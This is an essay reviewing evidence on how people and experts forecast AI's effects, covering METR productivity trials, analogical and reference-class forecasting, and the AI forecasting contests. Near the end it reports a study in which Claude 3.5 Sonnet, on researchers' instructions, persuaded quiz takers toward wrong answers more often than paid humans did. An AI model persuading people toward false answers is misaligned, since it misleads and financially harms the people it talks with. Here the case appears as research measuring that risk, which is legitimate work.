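People's test scores only weakly predict how willing they are to use AI. The share of the variation in willingness that is associated with scores can be calculated from the published statistics as t²/(t² + df), where t measures how clearly the link stands out from chance and df is roughly the number of people. For the students, this is 3.62²/(3.62² + 232), or about 5%. It is about 10% in a study of 1,006 Americans who chose between an AI and a person for five tasks, and 0.5% in a study of 1,000 people's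 general interest in AI products.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because they are more likely to find it magical. People who don't know how an AI can write a poem without having feelings are more likely to be awed by it, and the awe makes them want to use it. This explanation fits their last study, in which people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for tasks that people do not regard as distinctively human.

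Like Brooks, Tully and colleagues quote Clarke's third law, but one of their results counts against his worry that people will treat a technology that seems magical as having no limits. Among the 1,000 people in the study of general interest, those with lower scores found AI more magical but rated it as less capable. The researchers measured opinions, willingness and reported use, but not whether anyone's view of AI's abilities was correct, so it is unknown whether the lower scorers were wrong.

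The link may also be narrower than the title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed a study in which 401 people said how often they had used five types of AI tool in the past six months. For image generators, scheduling tools, website builders and health apps, people who scored one standard deviation higher had 0.68 times the odds of having used the tool, which would turn a 50% chance into about 40%. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was much weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for.

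Careless answers could produce this pattern. Someone who ticks boxes at random will fail the test and also report using scheduling tools and health apps that most people never use. Random ticks would stand out less for writing assistants, since honest answers about those were spread over the whole scale. The participants had passed an attention check at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

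### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial by the evaluation group METR compared people's judgments with a measured result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the developers first estimated how long it would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. Experts in machine learning and economics, who read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 for accuracy, also predicted the result.

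| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Predicted by economists | −39% |
| Predicted by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Predicted by the developers | −24% |
| Estimated by the developers afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the machine learning experts expected it to take 62 minutes with AI, but it took 119. Their knowledge of how models work gave them almost no advantage over the economists. Both groups may have relied on earlier trials, in which AI had sped programmers up by 21% and 56%. Those trials used exercises set by the researchers, such as writing a very basic web server, while the tasks in this study came from large, mature projects with strict standards.

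The developers came closer, perhaps because they knew their own projects. But working with the tools barely changed their estimates, which were wrong by 39 percentage points at the end of the trial. One likely reason is that a developer who completes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers would have been wrong to think AI had saved them a fifth of their time. METR (2025) therefore considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

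METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) warned in February that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

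The time saved also seems to have varied with the task and the developer. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speedup of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. A developer who judged AI by one type of work could therefore be quite wrong about how much it helps with another.

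### Simple tasks and the effect of practice

People struggle to estimate how long programming takes, but they also misjudge the time AI saves on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot.

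| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, so they overestimated the saving by 48.2 seconds. They estimated their own speed without AI fairly well, and 42.9 seconds of the error came from expecting the work with AI to go faster than it did. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than people had expected the whole task to take. On the easier half of the tasks, using AI made people 10 seconds slower.

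Using AI was not necessarily a mistake, because people who worked with it reported less mental effort (1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 without it). They had expected a bigger difference, however.

In the third study, participants did two tasks either alone or with AI, then chose whether to use AI for two easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also less likely to think the easy tasks would be quicker without it, so a few minutes of practice had made their judgment worse. Two tasks are weak evidence of what months of practice would do, but METR's developers typically had tens or hundreds of hours of experience with language models and still misjudged the effect of using them.

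Both sets of trials are about how much time AI saves, not what it can do. A chatbot can add 27 and 56, and someone who overestimates the time it saves might still know exactly which sums it gets wrong.

### Knowing the latest results

Of the three kinds of knowledge, familiarity with recent results seems most likely to improve accuracy, though the evidence is limited. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that they lowered their estimates because they remembered the 2025 trial, but they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less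 with their work.

The survey did not measure anyone's real gains, so its results don't show which group was right. Some of the highest answers do seem exaggerated. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

Forecasts of AI progress give mixed evidence on whether knowing how AI works improves judgement of it. Everyone on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw the same recent scores, and the AI researchers and economists agreed, which suggests that knowing how the models work added little. But the public still expected slower progress, so seeing the same scores was not enough to make all the groups agree.

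Results also go out of date. In July 2025, someone who knew that AI had slowed experienced developers by 19% had better evidence than the economists or the machine learning experts had when they made their predictions. By February 2026, METR believed newer tools were probably speeding such developers up, so anyone still relying on the 19% figure was likely to be wrong about the direction of the effect.

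## When an analogy supports a forecast: the logic and the experiments

Someone who doesn't know how a technology works or how it did on the latest tests can still compare it with something familiar. Governments also reason by analogy. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) cites research showing that a third of the testimony at the Senate hearing on America's first development aid program and most of the early decisions in the Vietnam War rested on analogies.

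### What the shared features have to do

In an argument from analogy, the source and the target share some features, the source has a further feature, and so the target probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, gives an example from 1785. Thomas Reid noted several ways in which other planets resemble Earth and concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they might have living creatures too. For Mars, the comparison looks like this:

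| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on an axis | Turns on an axis |
| Supports life | May support life |

Judging an argument by analogy by counting similarities and subtracting differences lets in absurd conclusions. For example, the relation "is the same color as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do.

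The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better test in 1966. She distinguished the horizontal relations in such a table, which are the resemblances between source and target, from the vertical ones, which connect the features within each column. In a good argument, she held, the vertical relations are causal, so the shared features help to bring about the further one. She also required that the target not lack anything essential to that causal story. (Her third requirement, that the two cases visibly resemble each other, would rule out many successful analogies in mathematics and physics.)

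The psychologist Dedre Gentner also gives little weight to surface resemblance. In *Analogy* (2025), she defines an analogy as a similarity in which two things share a system of relations, whether or not they are otherwise alike. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but in a simple model of the atom, small bodies circle a heavy center as planets circle the sun. In her theory, called structure mapping, a feature is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a connected system of relations than if it stands alone.

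Bartha objects that a closer match can make an argument worse. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life may exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the shared cold counts against the conclusion. If a closer match always helped, the lakes would be better evidence for life on Mars now than for life there in the past.

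Bartha's own account has two conditions. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon meets both conditions. In 1610 he saw points of light on the moon's dark side, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, mountaintops catch the sun while the plains below are still dark, because a peak reaches up into rays that pass over the plain. Nothing known about the moon would stop sunlight from traveling in straight lines there. The moon differs from Earth in many other ways, but none of them matters to this explanation. The connection is even exact enough to give a height. If a peak lights up at a distance d from the edge of sunlight, on a moon of radius r, its height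 is

h = √(r² + d²) − r.

With r = 1,737 km and d = 100 km, h is about 2.9 km.

Reid's argument fails the first condition, since nobody had shown that Earth has life because it has a moon or turns on an axis. It also fails the second for planets that later turned out to be far too hot or too cold. Philosophers have disagreed about how bad the argument was when Reid made it. John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about what life requires, while Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid drew only a modest conclusion.

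The connection in the source does not have to be a known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its crooked path and its passage through metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He knew that the properties went together but could not explain why, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." Many good analogies show only that an idea deserves a test, so a forecaster who needs a probability has to get it from somewhere else.

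The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, and thinks each depends on facts about the particular case. This makes analogies hard for a layperson to judge, because they have to find out what produced the outcome in the source and whether anything in the target would prevent it. The source is usually easier to check, since it is familiar and often in the past, but checking the target takes some knowledge of the technology the person does not understand. An analogy therefore reduces how much a person needs to know about mechanisms, but they still need to know something about them.

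An analogy can fail because the outcome of the source case is not yet established, however similar the two cases are. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered most comparable. Two critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

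### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong tell this story because the officials found one analogy and looked no further. They suspected that people generally stop searching once an analogy supports what they already expect, so they designed a procedure to keep them going:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, if possible with a list of ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
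3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible.
4. Each expert lists how every analogy resembles the situation and differs from it, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the listed ending closest to what happened in the analogy.
5. The administrator turns these answers into a forecast by a fixed rule, such as choosing the ending of the analogy with the highest rating.

One expert, for instance, considered a telephone company's hostile bid for a rival and recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome in which the bid succeeds at about the price offered, so under the rule that outcome became the forecast. The other two analogies did not affect it.

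Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts would not recognize them. Some experts used the procedure and others predicted the ending without it. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
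| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Athletes' pay demand | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Investment in new factories | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
| Deal to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Water dispute between two countries | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

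Unaided experts barely beat chance. The procedure did better than they did in seven of the eight conflicts, and the average gain across all eight was 14 percentage points. If the procedure made no difference, an average gain this large would occur about 4% of the time. But accuracy rose from 50% to 92% in the water dispute, where one country threatened to bomb another's dam, and fell from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. Most of the improvement came from the water dispute and the athletes' pay demand, and without them the average gain is about 5 points.

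The groups were also small. In the nurses' dispute, 8 of the 14 forecasts from analogies were right, and three more correct forecasts would have put the procedure ahead.

A more serious weakness is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They considered this unnecessary because they wanted people with expertise, not a representative sample. But random assignment is meant to make the groups comparable, and these groups may not have been. Fewer experts replied when the task was longer, so those who completed the longer task may have been keener or better informed.

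Green and Armstrong also classed experts as unaided if they could think of no analogy. Their published counts show that all eight unaided forecasts in the water dispute came from these experts. The jump from 50% to 92% is therefore a difference between experts who couldn't think of a similar dispute and experts who could. The second group may simply have known more about such disputes.

This explains at most part of the result. In six of the conflicts, some experts were not asked for analogies, and they averaged about 32%, by a calculation from the published tables. Experts who were asked, including those who came up with none, averaged about 43% in the same six conflicts. That is a gain of about 11 points, though the groups were self-selected and the inventors of the method ran the test.

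The best results came from experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, either personally or through someone close to them. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the rest. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to have lived through a similar dispute. The experience may have helped because the experts knew what had produced the outcome, as Bartha's first condition requires. General experience did not help, as experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse with the procedure than those with fewer.

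The fixed rule also seems to have helped. In 22 cases, an expert listed analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. These forecasts were right 25% of the time, while forecasts made by applying the rule to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

### Novices, experts and role-players

Green and Armstrong later compared experts with novices on eight real conflicts. Without a method, the experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. This fits the slight advantage over chance in the table. A layperson therefore gains very little by asking a conflict specialist for an unaided prediction.

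Green got the most accurate forecasts from students. He gave them the roles of the parties in eight conflicts, let them negotiate, and used their decisions as forecasts. These forecasts were right 62% of the time, compared with about a third for game theorists and 45% for experts who used structured analogies. The experts he consulted had expected that experts would be more accurate than students whatever the method.

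A role-play can be seen as an analogy built for the case being forecast. Its source is an artificial conflict in which the parties have the same interests and options as the real ones. If those drive the decision, the outcome should carry over. The method works only for decisions that people make, because students cannot act out how an untested machine will behave.

### A later test

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) tested a simpler version of structured analogies on two government programs in an EU country. One gave university students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The researchers asked 55 experts five questions, such as what share of eligible students would buy a laptop (87% did). Twenty experts forecast unaided. Another 20 used analogies, and this time they made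 the final forecasts themselves instead of leaving them to a rule.

Unaided forecasts missed the true value by 95% on average, and forecasts from analogies missed it by 87%, reducing the error by 8.4%. This small gain depends on one question, how many weeks it would take for half of the students to join. The answer was 3.5 weeks, and the average error was 214% for unaided experts and 146% for those using analogies. On the other four questions, the experts using analogies did worse, with an average error of 72% compared with 65% for unaided experts.

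So the later test gives the method little support, although it used a slightly different version. Its experts recalled only about one analogy each, and in Green and Armstrong's study, forecasts by people with a single analogy were also unimpressive (38% correct).

One group of five experts did much better. They met in a restaurant, pooled their analogies and argued until they agreed, and their average error was 43%, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. The restaurant group had three or four analogies per program, but all five members also ranked high in expertise, and there was only one such group. Nikolopoulos and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the analogies, the discussion or the people made the forecasts more accurate.

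### Irrelevant resemblances

The features that bring an analogy to mind are often not the ones that matter. Thomas Gilovich demonstrated this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), which asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. Although they judged football players for a living, they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

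Gilovich then asked 42 political science students to recommend a response to an imaginary international crisis. Irrelevant details in the description, such as the name of the hall where officials met, recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. The students' recommendations differed depending on which war the details recalled. These studies were small and used invented cases, so they are better evidence that such details can sway people than of how often they do in real decisions.

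A layperson thinking about a new machine is at least as exposed to this danger, because the machine's appearance and name are the parts that anyone can see. The danger may also persist after a better comparison turns up. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) cites earlier research in which the analogies people chose first continued to dominate their judgment after they saw more suitable ones.

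### Forecasting sales from similar products

Goodwin and colleagues studied how well analogies predict the sales of new electronic products, which have no sales history. Companies use analogies for this. In the 1990s, managers forecasting subscriptions to satellite television considered whether the pattern would be more like that of color television in the 1960s or cable in the 1980s, and chose cable.

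To turn such a comparison into numbers, forecasters often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people buy a new product on their own initiative and others because they see people around them with it. If m is the number of people who will eventually buy the product and Y is the number who already have, the number of new buyers in a year is

p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y).

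Here p measures how readily people buy without the influence of other buyers, and q measures how strongly they imitate. Suppose p = 0.02 and q = 0.4. Nobody has the product at the start, so 2% of the eventual buyers get it in the first year. By the end of the fifth year about 20% have it, or about 32% if q is 0.7 instead. The forecaster takes p and q from an older product and estimates m separately, for example from a survey.

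Goodwin and colleagues fitted the model to 23 products sold in the United States before 1995, such as fax machines and cordless telephones. They used the results to forecast the sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. Each error below is the typical gap between forecast and actual annual sales, as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

| Where p and q came from | Average error |
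|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known only afterwards | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, picked afterwards | 30.1% |
| One analogy picked at random | 69.3% |
| The most similar product | 64.9% |
| The average of the five most similar products | 53.4% |
| The average of all 23 products | 53.3% |

The researchers judged similarity by 13 features, such as whether a product was portable and how many days a person on an average income had to work to buy it. Yet the most similar product was not a reliably better analogy than one picked at random, since the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging several analogies helped more than choosing one carefully, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

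Even the better methods missed by about half of a product's average sales. Errors in real forecasts would probably be larger, because the researchers took m from sales figures that nobody has before a launch.

One reason for the errors was a change in how people buy. The newer products had much higher values of q, even after the researchers allowed for their shorter sales records. Perhaps the internet made word of mouth more powerful, or prices fell faster. Either would be the kind of difference that Bartha's second condition concerns, and nobody could have looked it up in 1995.

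Averaging did not help in the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied. They pooled all the experts' analogies in four ways, and each way was 39% or 40% accurate, compared with 46% when they used each expert's closest analogy. This may be because the experts knew many of their cases firsthand and could tell which similarities were important. Goodwin and colleagues had a list of features but no good way to know which ones affected sales.

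*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews forecasts made before a product's launch. It concludes that analogies, managers' judgment and customer surveys are each likely to be inadequate alone, and recommends combining them, with a formal model at the center.

### Many cases instead of one

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's most experienced curriculum developer to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He added that the present team was probably below average, and it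 ended up taking eight years.

The developer had known all this when he made his own forecast, but had not used it. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to treat each problem as unique. They build a forecast from the plan in front of them, which the paper calls the inside view, and neglect statistics from past cases.

Reference class forecasting starts with those statistics. The forecaster chooses a set of past cases, called a reference class, finds out how they ended, uses that spread of outcomes as the initial forecast for the new case, and then adjusts it cautiously for anything special about that case. Based on the developer's recollections, the team should have started with a 40% chance of never finishing and almost no chance of finishing within 30 months. They did not need to know what would delay them, because the record of the earlier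 projects already included every kind of delay. The method is therefore attractive to someone who does not understand the mechanisms involved.

The story is one anecdote, and the class came from one man's memory. But an experiment that Green and Armstrong describe supports the same conclusion. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought about similar past tasks gave less optimistic estimates and were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

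*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested whether many cases are better than a few familiar ones. In its first study, on private-equity investments, forming a class of cases worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes such an exercise. Investors who worked through their own plan for an investment expected a median return of about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that their figure was more than double what the most similar ones had returned. The comparison doesn't show what their investments went on to earn, and some deals are better than average, although most can't be.

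In their second study, the researchers forecast what films would earn. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that people saw a film's poster and a one- or two-line description, then rated how similar it was to each of 40 other films. Adding these ratings to ordinary information such as the budget reduced the average error to 25%. Lovallo and colleagues report that their similarity-based forecasts beat regression models, the usual statistical method. The raters were paid with a movie ticket and needed no knowledge of the film business.

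According to Lovallo, the head of a major studio put his own average error in predicting a film's earnings at about 100%. He said he usually compared a new film with one other, and never with more than two. His 100% figure is imprecise, because his example was a prediction of $100 million for a film that makes $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of 100% of actual earnings in the first case and 33% in the second. He still turned down Lovallo's offer of help, saying he did not want evidence that he should have chosen other films.

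### Choosing the class

Every case belongs to many classes, and a forecast can depend on which one is used. In the 1970s the music company EMI began selling the CT scanner, a medical imaging machine developed by its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who won a Nobel Prize for it. EMI's prospects might have looked excellent if it was compared with other companies that had inventions that good. Lovallo would have compared it with newcomers to the medical device business, whose chances he describes as quite low. EMI lost money and left the market after established companies such as Siemens brought out their own scanners. Lovallo's choice of class looks right, but he made it knowing the outcome.

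A narrow class contains cases that are more like the new one, but fewer of them. Suppose 45 of 100 projects of a broad type succeeded (45%), and 3 of the 4 most similar to the new project did (75%). The typical chance error in such a rate is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the rate and n is the number of cases. This is about 5 percentage points for the broad class and 22 for the narrow one. The 30-point gap could therefore be largely luck, and a cautious forecaster would stay closer to 45%.

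The obvious category is not always a useful class either. Goodwin and colleagues examined published figures for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After allowing for differences such as launch date and market size, they found no significant differences in p or q between the groups. Knowing that a product was electronic was therefore almost no help in predicting how its sales would grow.

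People can also pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. Lovallo advises a team, including its most senior decision maker, to agree on the cases before anyone sees the result. This prevents people from swapping cases afterwards, but they can still agree on a bad class at the start.

A reference class may be bad because what its members share has nothing to do with the outcome. Yudkowsky opens *The Outside View's Domain* with an argument from Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates argues that sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are opposites too, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the underworld. Socrates puts death in a class with sleep because both have opposites, but having an opposite is not what makes a sleeper wake up.

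Lovallo says he has never met a problem for which he could not find a reference class. One can surely always find some class, but its record may no longer apply. To judge whether it does, a forecaster can ask what Bartha asks of a single analogy, which is whether the causes of the earlier outcomes could produce this one or something has changed. For example, the panelists who judged AI's chances on the Millennium Prize problems by mathematicians' past record had the right problems in their class, but the tools had changed since mathematicians set that record.

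## Comparisons with earlier technologies, the brain and evolution

People who forecast AI have compared it with electricity, the first airplanes, the human brain and human evolution. Each of these has a history, so a reader can derive a forecast about AI from the comparison and check it against what has happened so far.

### Electricity and slow adoption

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity did little for productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. Factory owners who switched to electric power saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers.

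Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread in a similar way. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so they think even a sudden advance in methods would take decades to transform the economy. Narayanan still expects AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, Prospect reported in 2025.

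They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

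*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious institutions. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without waiting for the hospital to reorganize. If that is right, AI does not face the obstacle that delayed the gains from electricity, and we should not expect the same 40-year delay.

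The two sides are partly measuring different things. The 76% figure counts doctors who use ChatGPT at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor care about how much people use it, so both sets of figures can be true. Since then, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, but AI has had no large effect on employment or total output. The lack of a large effect is only weak evidence for the electricity comparison. Someone looking at American productivity in 1886, four years after Edison's station opened, would also have seen no effect, and could not have known whether the gains were five years away or 35.

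Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers can't let a car learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so it is possible to learn much faster than today's systems do. But teenagers have already spent 16 years learning how people and objects move, and nobody yet knows how to give a car the same knowledge.

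### Whether AI can outdo people at forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two claims about AI's limits that do not depend on the analogy with electricity. They think there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other tasks, they argue, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and skilled people already perform close to the best possible level. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

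The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits had reached the limit, then individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of them in 2020. These earlier estimates of the limit would have been too low, but that doesn't show how much forecasting can still improve. Weather forecasts, for instance, become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

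Metaculus has run five contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI bots. A score below zero means the bots were less accurate. The first four results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) and the last from Metaculus (2026).

| Contest | Bots' score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
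| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots nearly caught up with the human team, although extrapolating from the first four scores would have suggested that they would fall further behind. The human team still did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

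Extrapolation worked better on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025 the institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

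Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, although research has found that teams forecast better. It also suspects that the AI systems copy prediction markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. People could be suspected of the same. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten the market prices they were given by more than chance could explain. The two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median.

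In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours developing the winning bot. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about four months.

These results have changed at least one skeptic's mind. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster writes that he doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool, because they did not seem good at producing new insights. He dropped that argument when they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He also now thinks that people often rely on judgment because analysis would take them too long, and that AI can simply do the analysis. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in this conclusion.

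*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, where Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and the best evidence so far shows rough equality. If people are close to the limit of what anyone can know, AI should catch up with them and then stop gaining. The AI Futures Project would instead expect AI to pull ahead, so the next few years will be a better test.

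Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) considers AI at least equal to top forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists types of question where nobody has shown this, including forecasts over many years and conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The leading human and AI forecasters are also both weak at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The methods that work in other fields start from how often similar things have happened before, and this approach may fail when the trend is steep.

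The evidence on persuasion is older and less direct. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. During the quiz, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

| Assigned answer | Claude succeeded | Person succeeded |
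|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the 10-point difference between Claude and the human persuaders is more informative than the 45.7% figure. Claude's persuasiveness also declined over the ten questions, while people's did not. The quiz takers who believed a wrong answer lost money, but they did not know they were acting against their interests. The human persuaders were paid but not trained. The experiment therefore makes the prediction about persuasion less plausible, but it does not test it.

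### Past technologies as a measuring scale

The statistician Nate Silver devised a "Technological Richter Scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which level AI would reach by 2040.

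| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' answers changed the most. In 2025 they most often chose credit cards as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often chose electricity. The share of experts who considered electricity's level the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

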